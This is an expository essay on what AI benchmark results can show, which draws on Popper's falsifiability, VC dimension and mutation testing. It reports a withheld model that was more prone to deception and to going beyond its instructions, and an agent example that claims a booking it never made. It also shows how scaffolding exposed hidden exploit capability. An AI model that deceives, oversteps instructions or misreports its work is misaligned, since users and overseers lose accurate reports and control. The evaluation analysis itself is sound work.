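# Measuring the empirical content of AI evaluations and benchmarks

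## What a benchmark result is taken to show

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the responses that researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), in which Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues review about 110 critical studies, traces the word to land surveying, where a bench mark was a groove in a fixed surface used as a reference point for measuring heights. "Evaluation" is a broader term that also covers open-ended testing, such as red teaming, in which people try to provoke a system into misbehaving.

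*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA had funded much early AI work based on promises that researchers did not keep, and in the late 1980s it needed a way to tell whether projects were making progress. It chose a narrow problem, published data for building systems, and scored every system on data that its builders had not seen. The method spread well beyond computer science. Structural biologists compare protein-prediction models in the same way, and the models behind a 2024 Nobel Prize had first beaten all earlier methods on that field's benchmark. As the method spread, people began to draw much larger conclusions from the scores than DARPA's officials had in mind.

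### From a score to a claim

A benchmark consists of items, each of which is a task or question together with a rule for scoring the response. The grader decides whether a response passes, and it may be an answer key, a program, a person or another AI model. The choice of grader can change the result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) that books flights. If the agent tells the customer that the booking went through, a grader that checks only the conversation would pass it, but a grader that checks the database would pass it only if a reservation exists there. The score summarizes the grader's verdicts, usually as the share of items that the system passed.

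People rarely want a benchmark score for its own sake. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that users and policymakers care much less about any one mathematical benchmark than about whether a system can do mathematics, since that determines whether it can file their taxes or price their insurance. The target claim is the statement that someone uses a score to support. The target domain is the set of cases that the claim covers, with a weight for each kind of case. For a program that tutors children in arithmetic, the domain might be all the sums that pupils will bring to it, with common sums weighted more heavily than rare ones.

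No benchmark contains the whole of such a domain, so using a score to support a target claim requires an inference from tested cases to untested ones. This inference has two steps. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the shorter one, from benchmark accuracy to generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the set, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do across the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are less certain because they also depend on which questions were included in the set. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

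Predicting how a system will perform in real use is harder than predicting how it will do on similar questions, and statistics alone cannot justify the prediction. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. One can predict a similar result on other questions from the same set, but the system might do much better or worse on the problems hackers and defenders actually face, which are not drawn from it. A score therefore supports a target claim only together with further assumptions about how the tested cases relate to the untested ones, which is the central argument of Freiesleben and Zezulka.

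### Four forms of claim

How much a single result can establish depends on the kind of claim being tested. The easiest claim to establish is that a system can do a task at least once, because one success proves it and later failures do not disprove it. Barnett and Thiergart call such a success a lower bound on capability.

"The system does X reliably" is a claim about a rate, and it has no definite meaning until someone names the rate (99 times in 100, say). A single attempt can neither prove nor refute it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, warns that one completed run can be good evidence that a task is feasible and still tell us little about rare bad outcomes. Engineers measure feasibility and reliability separately. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Anthropic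 calculates pass^k for an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that three all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. On the same assumption, the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

Safety claims are often negative, such as "the system cannot do X" or "the system never does Y". Both rule something out altogether, so one counterexample refutes either claim, but no number of trials without one proves it. The philosopher Karl Popper measured a theory's content by what it rules out, and by that measure both claims have a great deal of content. If a model knows how to write malware but always declines to do so for customers, though, "never writes malware for customers" is true and "cannot write malware" is false. A counterexample to "cannot" may use any prompt, tool or extra training that works, but a counterexample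 to "never, in ordinary use" must come from ordinary use.

It is harder to show with a benchmark that a model cannot do something than that it can. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading models, exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project named Naptime then gave the same model different scaffolding, which is the software that provides a model's tools and organises its work. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the model then exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities at the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The 5% result was therefore far below what the model could already do.

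People often weaken "never" to a very low rate. Commercial aviation, for example, has a design target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites this figure as an analogy, not as a target for AI. Such a claim is logically a claim about reliability, so one accident does not contradict it, although most people would stop believing it if an accident happened in the first week of flying.

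### What counts as a failure

Because the forms differ, an outcome on an item is a failure if it counts against the target claim, whether or not the answer is wrong. When the claim is that a system can do algebra, a wrong answer is a failure. When the claim is that a system cannot help someone build a weapon, a correct and usable answer is a failure, and a muddled one counts in favour of the claim. The same response can be a success for one claim and a failure for another. For example, finding a working attack on a piece of software is a success for a company selling the model to security teams, but a failure for a company claiming that the model is no use to criminals.

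Navaie notes that most AI research tries to demonstrate what a system can do, while safety research has to give evidence of what a system will not do, even under pressure. This difference affects how much harm a faulty test item does. Anthropic advises engineers that when a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable model. A broken task makes the model look weaker than it is, which in an ordinary capability test is annoying for the developer. In a test for a dangerous capability, the same fault makes the model look safer than it is, and the developer has little reason to look for it.

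### Release decisions and regulation

These distinctions matter partly because companies use benchmark results to decide whether to deploy a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it also requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold. Placing a model below a threshold means accepting a claim of the form "cannot do X", based largely on test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model's release in November, has separate sections for the evaluations behind its High and Critical assessments in biology, and others for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

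Tests of behaviour can also stop a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a system acts as its developers and users intend. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had also become more persistent in completing tasks. Such persistence would probably raise a model's score on a coding test, but it may well be the source of the failures on a test of whether the model stays within its instructions.

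Governments have also begun to rely on benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues point to several provisions of the European Union's AI Act. Benchmarks are to inform its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, and will help decide which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk, a class with extra duties. In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its safety practices fit the Act's code of practice and California's law on frontier AI. In the United States, NIST introduced a voluntary draft guide, mainly for technical staff, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). NIST expects good evaluation reports to inform decisions about which AI systems to buy, but adds that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

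### Two ways to grade a test

If so much depends on tests, people need a way to tell which tests are more informative. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggest judging a test by whether it is designed to find problems or by how closely it resembles use. One part of the card covers evaluations with "challenging prompts", and another covers a forecast of misbehaviour from a simulation of deployment, based on the internal traffic of Codex, the company's coding agent.

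A detection measure grades a test by the failures it finds, or would find if they were there. Someone using this measure will fill a test with hard, strange and hostile cases, and will consider a test that every system passes nearly worthless. Navaie takes this view, arguing that if a model scores 99.9% on a benchmark, the failures in the remaining 0.1% are more informative than the score, because a safety claim has to rule out failures. That is right for a claim that a system never does Y, but the score is the relevant result for a claim about how often a system succeeds.

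A coverage measure grades a test by how much of the target domain its items represent. This is close to what psychologists call content validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of the thing measured or only a part that is easy to measure. On this view, a test made up entirely of traps is poor however many failures it finds, because it leaves out most of what the system will meet. Practical advice for engineers does not always distinguish coverage from finding failures. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and says that turning users' complaints into test cases makes a test reflect actual usage. This keeps the test close to what users ask for, but it over-represents the requests that went wrong, because satisfied users rarely write in.

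### A support assistant and three tests

To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' messages. Of these messages, 90% are routine ("Where is my parcel?"), 9% are unusual (a refund on a partly returned order paid for with two cards) and 1% are dangerous, meaning that a bad answer could do serious harm. For example, a customer might ask which cleaning products are safe to mix, or a thief might try to persuade the assistant to hand over someone else's account. A failure is any response that is wrong, harmful or against the shop's rules.

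The assistant fails on 1% of routine requests, 10% of unusual ones and 30% of dangerous ones. Weighted by how common each kind is, these rates give an overall failure rate of 0.9% + 0.9% + 0.3%, or 2.1%. The shop does not know these rates and can only estimate them by testing. It has the budget for 300 test items, which three members of staff would use in different ways.

| Kind of request | Share of requests | True failure rate | Items in test A | Items in test B | Items in test C |
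|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1% | 270 | 0 | 100 |
| Unusual | 9% | 10% | 27 | 0 | 100 |
| Dangerous | 1% | 30% | 3 | 300 | 100 |
| All | 100% | 2.1% | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Test A has the same mix of requests as the shop's traffic, test B contains only dangerous requests, and test C contains an equal number of each kind. Suppose that within each kind the staff pick items at random from the requests customers send, and that the grader makes no mistakes. Test B is likely to find more failures than test A, but A represents the shop's traffic better, so how someone ranks the two depends on which criterion they use. Test C includes every kind of request, though in proportions that no customer base would produce.

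The shop might want to claim that its assistant handles at least 97 requests in 100 properly, which is true. It might instead want to claim that the assistant never gives a harmful answer to a dangerous request, which is false if even one of its failures on those requests does harm. Test A has only three items that are relevant to the second claim, and test B has none from the 99% of requests that mostly determine whether the first is true.

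## Empirical content as what a claim rules out

A test item is relevant to a claim only if some outcome on it would count against the claim. Karl Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, used the same idea to explain how much information a scientific theory gives about the world. He defined a theory's empirical content as the class of its potential falsifiers, which are statements reporting observable events that would contradict the theory.

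The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this with Popper's contrast between Einstein and Freud. General relativity implies that starlight passing close to the sun bends by a particular amount, so Arthur Eddington's measurements during the eclipse of 1919 could have refuted it. Popper thought that psychoanalysis could not be refuted this way, because it could explain both why one man drowns a child (repression) and why another risks his life to save one (sublimation), and so ruled out neither.

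A claim's content in this sense does not depend on whether the claim is true. A self-contradiction rules out everything, and a tautology such as "the model will either pass or fail" rules out nothing. A bare claim that something exists also has no potential falsifiers, since failing to find a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. "The system can do X" is a claim of this kind if it means that some way of getting X out of the system exists. It then has no empirical content, even though a regulator would very much want to know whether it is true. Popper's notion describes how exposed a claim is to refutation, so it is a poor guide to the value of claims that people establish by observing a success.

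Claims about rates raise a different difficulty, which is that they are not strictly falsifiable. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability II*, discusses Elliott Sober's example of a coin that has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads on each toss. A thousand tails in a row would make this very hard to believe but would not contradict it. Likewise, an assistant that handles 97% of requests properly could in principle fail all 300 items of a random test. Lutz proposes to count a theory as empirically significant whenever it is not empirically equivalent to a tautology. This admits theories that only assign probabilities to observations, and keeps falsifiability as a special case. However, the criterion is yes-or-no and does not measure how much content a theory has. An evaluator can make a rate claim falsifiable by deciding in advance which results will count as a refutation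 (more than 20 failures in 300, say).

### Universality and precision

Popper mostly compares claims by inclusion. One claim is more falsifiable than another if its potential falsifiers include all of the other's and some more. If neither claim's potential falsifiers include all of the other's, the two claims are non-comparable.

His example uses four possible laws of astronomy. The strongest is that all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles. Limiting it to planets weakens it by lowering its universality. Replacing circles with ellipses weakens it by lowering its precision, because a circle is a special kind of ellipse. Doing both gives "all planets move in ellipses", which follows from each of the other three. But "all planets move in circles" and "all heavenly bodies move in ellipses" are non-comparable. A planet on a stretched ellipse would refute only the first, and a moon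 on an egg-shaped orbit would refute only the second.

Claims about the shop's assistant can have the same structure. If a correct answer is never harmful, then "every message gets a correct answer" is a stronger claim than both "every routine message gets a correct answer" and "every message gets a harmless answer". We can't tell by logic alone which of the two weaker claims rules out more, so a shop choosing between them has to decide which failures it cares about.

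### Tests have no content of their own

A benchmark has empirical content only through a claim that its results could refute, because a set of questions contains no claim to contradict. For example, the results of the shop's test B could refute a claim about dangerous requests but not one about routine requests.

How much a claim rules out differs from how much of that a test could detect. Suppose a developer claims that a model never helps with fraud in any language, but tests it only in English. The claim has a lot of empirical content, but the test can only find counterexamples in English. The opposite problem is also common. A benchmark may have excellent, difficult items, but if the claim is that the model "shows promising reasoning", it is hard to name a pattern of answers that would contradict it.

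### Ten items and 1,024 outcomes

On a finite test, one can count the outcomes a claim rules out. Ten items, each marked right or wrong, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of results. The claim "the model will get at least 9 items right" permits 11 of them (one with no errors and ten with a single error) and rules out 1,013. "At least 8" also permits the 45 patterns with two errors, so it permits 56 and rules out 968. Every pattern that refutes "at least 8" also refutes "at least 9", so "at least 9" has more content whether one compares the number of patterns ruled out or checks whether one set of ruled-out patterns includes the other.

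Popper also suggests a numerical measure, often written ct, which is one minus the claim's logical probability. He uses "logical probability" to mean the probability that a claim has because of its form, before any evidence. If all 1,024 patterns are equally probable, "at least 9" has a content of 1 − 11/1,024, or 0.989, and "at least 8" has a content of 0.945.

Suppose now that the grader marks every item in two parts, the method and the final answer, and passes the item only if both are right. There are 20 marks instead of ten, and 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 patterns. Each item can go wrong in three ways, so "at least 9" permits 1 + 10 × 3 = 31 patterns and rules out the other 1,048,545. Its content has risen to 0.99997, although the tasks and the model are exactly as they were. Other ways of assigning the probabilities move the numbers much further:

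| How the probabilities are assigned | Content of "at least 9 of 10" | Content of "at least 8 of 10" |
|---|---|---|
| Ten marks, all patterns equally probable | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Twenty marks, all patterns equally probable | 0.99997 | 0.9996 |
| All total scores from 0 to 10 equally probable | 0.818 | 0.727 |
| Each item independently has a 95% chance of being right | 0.086 | 0.012 |

The last row reflects what someone expects of a strong model, so it is not a logical probability in Popper's sense. It does match the common intuition that "at least 9 of 10" gives very little information about a model that everyone expects to pass.

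"At least 9" rules out more than "at least 8" in every row because it entails "at least 8". When neither of two claims entails the other, their ranking can depend on how the outcomes are divided. With one mark per item, "item 1 is right" rules out half of the patterns, and "items 2 and 3 are both right" rules out three quarters. If the grader then splits item 1 into three parts, all of which must be right, the first claim rules out seven eighths, more than the second. This could easily happen with a coding benchmark, where one task may have a single automatic check and the next may have thirty.

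Popper foresaw the problem when he noted that "there is a glass of water here" can be split into "there is a glass containing a fluid here" and "there is water here". He saw no natural point at which such splitting must stop. He also held that any scale for comparing all statements must contain an arbitrary element that does not come from logic. A count of the outcomes a claim rules out is therefore meaningful only if we state how outcomes are recorded.

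### How many observations a refutation takes

Popper also compared claims by the number of observations needed to refute them. This requires choosing a kind of simple report as the unit, such as "the planet was at this position at this time". A claim has dimension d if no combination of d such reports can refute it but some combination of d + 1 can. Three points determine a circle, so it takes a fourth to show that an orbit is not circular, and "all planets move in circles" therefore has dimension 3. The dimension is 4 for parabolas and 5 for ellipses. A lower dimension means more content, so this method can rank circles above parabolas, which inclusion cannot do. In a later addendum, Popper measured content as 1/(d + 1), which gives 1/4 for circles and 1/6 for ellipses.

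He thought this helped explain Kepler's success. Kepler began with circular orbits, a hypothesis simple enough for his data to refute clearly, and that refutation was his first real result.

Applied to the earlier examples, the measure behaves rather well. One transcript is enough to refute "the model never writes malware", so its dimension is 0 and its content is 1. Two wrong answers refute "at least 9 of 10", which gives 1/2, and three refute "at least 8", which gives 1/3. Marking each item in two parts makes no difference, because one bad part is enough to fail an item. (If either part were enough for a pass, it would take four bad parts to refute "at least 9", so the choice of unit has not gone away completely.)

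This measure does not account for scope. Refuting either "at most one error on these 10 items" or "at most one error on these 1,000 items" takes two errors, even if the 1,000 include the 10. Popper gives inclusion precedence wherever it applies, which correctly ranks the claim about 1,000 items higher.

### Grünbaum's objections

Popper wanted to use content to compare different theories as well as variations on one law. He held that science progresses by moving to theories with greater content, as when physicists replaced Newton's theory with Einstein's. In 1976 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum published a series of papers arguing that none of Popper's definitions of content supports this view. *Adhocness and Content-Increase* (Worrall, 2003) reconstructs the argument.

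It begins with size. Every theory has infinitely many consequences, and one can arrange the consequences of any theory in a list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. All the classes are therefore the same size, and counting cannot separate them. The same goes for classes of potential falsifiers, as Popper himself had pointed out. This leaves inclusion, which fails for rival theories in four steps:

1. Newton's and Einstein's theories disagree about some observations, so there is a possible result that Newton's theory predicts and Einstein's forbids.
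2. That result is a potential falsifier of Einstein's theory. It is not one of Newton's, because a consistent theory does not forbid what it predicts.
3. The contrary result, which Einstein's theory predicts, is in the same way a potential falsifier of Newton's theory and not of Einstein's.
4. Each class therefore has a member that the other lacks, so neither contains the other, and the theories are non-comparable.

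These steps apply to any two consistent theories that make conflicting predictions, in physics or elsewhere, including small revisions of a single theory. When the planet Uranus strayed from its calculated path, the astronomers Adams and Leverrier kept Newton's laws and assumed that there was an eighth planet, Neptune. This revision contradicted the old system rather than just adding to it, because the old system had only seven planets and so ruled out observations of Neptune that the new system permits.

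Claims about AI systems have the same problem. "The model will get exactly 9 of these 10 items right" and "the model will get exactly 8 right" contradict each other, so we cannot rank them by inclusion. If everyone agrees how to record the results, we can instead count the patterns of right and wrong answers that each claim rules out, which is 1,014 for "exactly 9" and 979 for "exactly 8". We cannot count this way for claims about all the prompts that anyone might type.

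The probability measure gives every claim a number, whether or not the classes overlap. Worrall still thinks it is obviously hopeless, because Popper also argued that every universal law has a logical probability of zero. In the simplest version of Popper's argument, each case has a probability of one half of fitting the law, independently of the rest. The probability that n cases all fit is then 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows without limit. Content is one minus the probability, so Newton's theory, Einstein's theory and every other universal theory have a content of one, and no change of theory can increase it. "Never writes malware" and "never writes malware or phishing emails" would also have the same content if they cover an unlimited number of prompts.

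This objection shows that the number alone can't compare the content of laws, but they can still be ordered by content. Popper had noticed the tie and proposed a "fine structure of content", in which a claim that has more content than another in every sufficiently large finite world also has more in an infinite one. That deals with the malware example and with circles and ellipses, but it gives up the number. One can also question whether laws have zero probability. Grünbaum's notes cite a 1973 paper by Colin Howson that rebuts Popper's arguments that they do and offers a counterexample. Anyone who rejects zero probabilities for laws gets different values of ct for different laws, but then has to defend the probabilities used to calculate them.

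### Worrall's repair

Worrall accepts that Popper's definitions fail and tries to rescue the intuition behind them, starting with an easier case than Einstein's. Galileo's law is that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate. According to Newton, the acceleration depends on the body's distance from the centre of the Earth, so it increases very slightly during the fall. The two laws contradict each other, but the tower of Pisa is so short compared with the Earth's radius that nobody could measure the difference in a fall from the top. Newton's theory therefore entails a replacement for Galileo's law that no such experiment could distinguish from the original, and it also entails a great deal about planets and comets. Galileo's law entails nothing close to Newton's theory, so Newton's theory has more content in this modified sense.

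A new theory can keep the equations of the old one exactly. Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in an elastic substance filling space. Maxwell's mature theory has no such substance, yet Fresnel's equations for reflected and refracted light follow from it unchanged. Worrall treats the move from Newton to Einstein as a mixed case, in which some terms change meaning and the equations agree only approximately.

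The same idea applies to claims about AI. Suppose one analyst claims that a model succeeds on 80% of tasks that take a skilled person an hour. A second analyst proposes a curve of success rates for every task length from a minute to a week, with a value of 79% at one hour. The claims are incompatible, so for Popper they are non-comparable. But a test of 300 one-hour tasks has a standard error of more than two percentage points and could not distinguish 79% from 80%. The curve has more content because it entails a claim nearly identical to the 80% claim, which does not entail anything close to the curve.

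How close is close enough depends on the test, however. With 100,000 one-hour tasks, the standard error falls to about an eighth of a percentage point, so the evaluator can tell 79% from 80%, and the curve no longer entails anything close enough to the 80% claim. The repair also ranks claims by content without measuring how much content each has, and it works only for claims about overlapping subject matter. It cannot rank "the model refuses to help with weapons" against "the model can solve algebra problems", though there is probably no good reason to want that ranking.

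For smaller revisions, Worrall gives up more of Popper's view. Leverrier also tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by assuming an unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. He used the same reasoning as for Neptune, and it too led to new predictions, but Vulcan does not exist. Worrall thinks the Neptune hypothesis succeeded because it increased correct content, and he concludes that one should judge such revisions by how much evidence supports them. That seems right for AI evaluation too, because a developer can add content to a claim about a model just by making it more extravagant, and the claim is useless if it is false.

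### The dimension used in machine learning

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, looks very much like Popper's dimension. It comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, and measures how flexible a whole family of hypotheses is.

Suppose a filter sorts messages into harmful and harmless using two measurements of each, so that every message is a point on a graph. The filter draws a straight line and treats everything on one side as harmful. The family consists of all such filters, one for every line and choice of side. A family shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them, at least one of its members gets all the labels right. Straight-line filters shatter any three points that do not lie in a row, because a suitable line exists for each of the eight possible labellings. They cannot shatter any set of four.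 For example, if the points form a square, with harmful messages at two opposite corners and harmless ones at the other two, no straight line separates them. The VC dimension of a family is the size of the largest set it can shatter, which here is 3.

Popper's dimension for the claim "some straight line separates the harmful messages from the harmless ones" is 2. No two messages at different points can refute the claim, but three on a straight line can, if the outer two are harmful and the middle one is harmless. With ten measurements per message instead of two, the VC dimension rises to 11 and Popper's dimension stays at 2. The VC dimension depends on the largest set of points that can be arranged so that the claim allows every labelling, whereas Popper's dimension depends on the smallest set that could refute the claim.

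The comparison also reveals an error in Popper's figures. No ellipse passes through three points that lie exactly in a line, so by his definition three observations could refute the hypothesis that an orbit is elliptical, and the hypothesis should have dimension 2 rather than 5. Measurement error weakens this objection, since nobody can observe that three points are exactly in line. Popper had counted adjustable parameters, and that count can be badly misleading. A family of sine waves that differ only in frequency has one parameter, yet for any number n it can shatter some set of n points, so its VC dimension is infinite.

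Widening the domain can have opposite effects on the two notions. For Popper, going from planets to all heavenly bodies adds potential falsifiers and makes a claim easier to refute. Widening the domain can never lower the VC dimension, because the family can still shatter every set of points it could before, and it may be able to shatter new ones. If all messages fell along a single line on the graph paper, straight-line filters could shatter only two of them. If messages can fall anywhere on the sheet, the filters can shatter three. The family can then fit more patterns of labels, so it is less falsifiable in the learning-theory sense.

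The two measures are compatible because they serve different purposes. The VC dimension is for someone who picks a hypothesis from a family after seeing the data and wants to know how far to trust it. If the dimension is finite and the data are a random sample, the theory guarantees, with a chosen probability, that the hypothesis's error on future cases will exceed its error in the sample by no more than a certain margin. This margin grows with the VC dimension and shrinks as the sample gets larger. Popper's measure is for a scientist who has already stated a claim about every case and is looking for a case that would refute it.

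A team that tries thousands of filters on one benchmark and reports the best should account for the flexibility of the family of filters it chose from. If the team tests only a single finished filter, the margin of error depends only on the sample size. In both cases the guarantee covers only future messages drawn from the same source as the sample. It does not cover an attacker who searches for a message the filter gets wrong, and the team can prepare for that only by searching for such messages first.

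### Claims about AI reasoning

In *The Refutability Gap*, the mathematician Elchanan Mossel (2026) applies Popper's criterion to reports that large language models reason like people and discover new science. Mossel argues that these are not rigorous scientific claims because nobody can refute them, and gives four reasons. Outsiders cannot search the training data, so they cannot tell whether a discovery is new or the model had already read it, perhaps in another language. Companies keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. Reports usually omit the full transcript, which hides how much the scientists contributed through their prompts. They also leave out failed attempts and do not show what the same researchers could have achieved with the same resources and no AI.

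These complaints are serious, but most of them do not show that the claims lack empirical content. "This proof was not in the training data" has potential falsifiers, namely any document in the data that contains the proof. A single line of the transcript could refute "The scientists gave no mathematical hints." But outsiders cannot check either claim, because they cannot see the training data or the transcript. Popper's view therefore still gives Mossel some support. He held that scientists may provisionally accept a report of an observation because others can test it further if they need to, and nobody outside the company can do that with private data.

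Other claims on Mossel's list do have too little empirical content. A report that a model shows "some level of general intelligence" rules out very little unless the report includes a result that would have counted against that conclusion. The claim that AI speeds up research is in between, because it has no definite meaning until someone specifies the comparison. Once they do, a trial that randomly assigned similar projects to work with or without the model could refute it.

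Mossel would require researchers to publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model itself and the complete transcript. For claims about efficiency, they would also have to list the people who worked on the project, their effort and their main resources. This is too strong a requirement for every claim about AI reasoning, because different claims need different disclosures. Others can use the transcript to check a claim about human help, searchable training data to check a claim about novelty, and a fixed copy of the model to check a claim about how often it succeeds.

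A machine-checked proof of a stated theorem needs none of these. When a model writes a proof in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, the checker verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. It doesn't matter who or what wrote the proof. Anyone with a copy of the file can run the check, and one invalid step would refute the claim that the file proves the theorem. That claim is therefore falsifiable, but the theorem itself has no empirical content, because no observation could contradict a mathematical truth.

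The checker does not establish who deserves the credit, so testing the claim "The model found this proof without human help" still requires the transcript, as Mossel argues. How well we can tell whether the proof is new depends on the theorem. If specialists had been trying to prove it for fifty years, their failure is good evidence that the training data contained no proof. There is no such evidence for an obscure lemma, and searching a copy of the data would be the best way to find out.

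## Counting the failures a test detects

A claim can rule out a great deal and still go unrefuted because nobody has found a counterexample. The simplest detection measure counts the counterexamples, or failures, that a test finds. Another counts distinct kinds of failure, so a hundred failures with the same cause count once. Testers can also put known faults into a system and calculate the share that the test finds.

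These versions rank the shop's three tests differently. We calculate the expected number of failures by multiplying the number of items of each kind by the assistant's failure rate on that kind, then adding the results. Test A, which has the same mix as the shop's traffic, should produce 2.7 failures on routine requests, 2.7 on unusual ones and 0.9 on dangerous ones, or 6.3 in all. Test B's 300 dangerous requests should produce 90 failures, and test C, with 100 requests of each kind, should produce 1 + 10 + 30 = 41.

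The staff could instead count how many of the three kinds of request produce at least one failure. Test B would score at most one. Test A has a 93% chance of finding a routine failure (1 − 0.99²⁷⁰), a 94% chance of finding an unusual one and a 66% chance of finding a dangerous one, so it would find 2.5 kinds on average, compared with 2.6 for Test C.

Suppose the staff plant faults in two copies of the assistant. One copy gives a wrong returns deadline in 2% of routine messages, and the other reveals account details in response to 10% of dangerous requests. If the staff recognise a planted fault whenever they see it, test A almost always finds the first but finds the second only 27% of the time.

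| Test | Expected failures | Kinds of request with a failure | Average share of planted faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.3 | 2.5 of 3 | 63% |
| B | 90 | 1 of 3 | 50% |
| C | 41 | 2.6 of 3 | 93% |

Test B ranks first on the number of failures and last on the other two measures. But its score for planted faults depends on where the staff put them. If both faults had affected 10% of dangerous requests, B would almost certainly have found both, while A would still have found each only 27% of the time.

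### Mutation testing

In mutation testing, software engineers plant faults in a program to check its test suite, the collection of automatic tests the program has to pass. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) sets out the usual terms. A mutant is a copy of the program with an artificial fault, made by following a rule called a mutation operator, such as "replace 'more than' with 'less than'". The suite kills a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

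Suppose a shop's checkout program has two rules. Delivery is free on orders of at least 5,000 pence, and the program applies discount A if A is larger than discount B, and otherwise applies B. The developer has written three tests: an order of 8,000 pence (free delivery), an order of 2,000 pence (no free delivery), and an order with discounts of 5% for A and 10% for B (the customer should get 10%). A tool makes five mutants of the program and runs the tests on each. The developer then adds a test with an order of exactly 5,000 pence, and the tool runs the tests again.

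| Change to the program | Three tests | Four tests |
|---|---|---|
| "at least 5,000" becomes "less than 5,000" | killed | killed |
| "at least 5,000" becomes "more than 5,000" | missed | killed |
| "at least 5,000" becomes "at least 5,001" | missed | killed |
| "A is larger than B" becomes "A is smaller than B" | killed | killed |
| "A is larger than B" becomes "A is at least as large as B" | missed | missed |

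The score rises from 40% to 80%. No test could kill the last mutant, because the altered rule matters only when the discounts are equal, and then the customer pays the same either way. Engineers call this an equivalent mutant and try to remove such mutants from the total. Removing it here would make the scores 50% and 100%. The second and third mutants behave identically to each other because orders come in whole pence, so the increase from the new test counts one fault twice.

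In real projects, the choice of total can change a mutation score substantially. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) reports one score as 26% when mutants in code the tests never run count as missed, and as 41% when the total excludes them. It also checked exhaustively for equivalent mutants in only two of its four modules, and warns that comparing its percentages with those of other studies is meaningless without knowing these choices.

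### Mutants and real faults

A mutation score is useful only if suites that kill mutants also catch the mistakes programmers make. The best-known evidence that they do comes from Just and colleagues, who studied 357 real faults in five open-source programs in 2014. Suites that killed more mutants tended to detect more real faults, regardless of how much of the code they ran. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) describes earlier work that reached a similar conclusion for carefully selected mutants. That earlier work also found that hand-planted faults can make a suite look worse at finding real faults than it is.

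*Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) examined almost 15 million mutants. Developers who used mutation testing wrote more tests, and fewer mutants survived as their suites improved. The paper also examined fixes for serious real faults and found that mutation testing would have revealed a gap in the tests when programmers introduced those faults.

The evidence against mutation scores concerns suite size. A suite of a thousand tests will usually kill more mutants and catch more real faults than a suite of ten, so the two numbers will rise together even if the mutation score predicts nothing that size alone doesn't. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Papadakis and colleagues found only weak correlations between mutation score and real fault detection over a large set of faults once they controlled for suite size.

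These findings are compatible. A surviving mutant can show a developer which test to write next, as it did with the order of 5,000 pence, even if the overall score ranks two suites poorly. A fairer comparison keeps the mutants and the number of tests the same and changes only how the tests decide what counts as correct. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* defends its main results with this kind of comparison.

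### Adding tests to a coding benchmark

Coding benchmarks usually grade programs by running tests on them, and a weak set of tests lets wrong programs pass. In 2023, a project called EvalPlus expanded the tests for HumanEval, OpenAI's set of 164 short programming problems, to about 80 times the original number. Scores fell by as much as 19% to 29%, depending on how many attempts the scoring allowed, and some models changed places in the ranking. The problems were the same, so the extra failures came entirely from stricter grading.

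The designers of a coding benchmark can check for this weakness before testing any model. They make mutants of the reference solutions, which are copies with small deliberate errors, and count how many the tests reject. Adding tests can also make a benchmark worse, because a bad test rejects correct programs, as has happened in the later benchmark SWE-bench.

### Models with planted flaws

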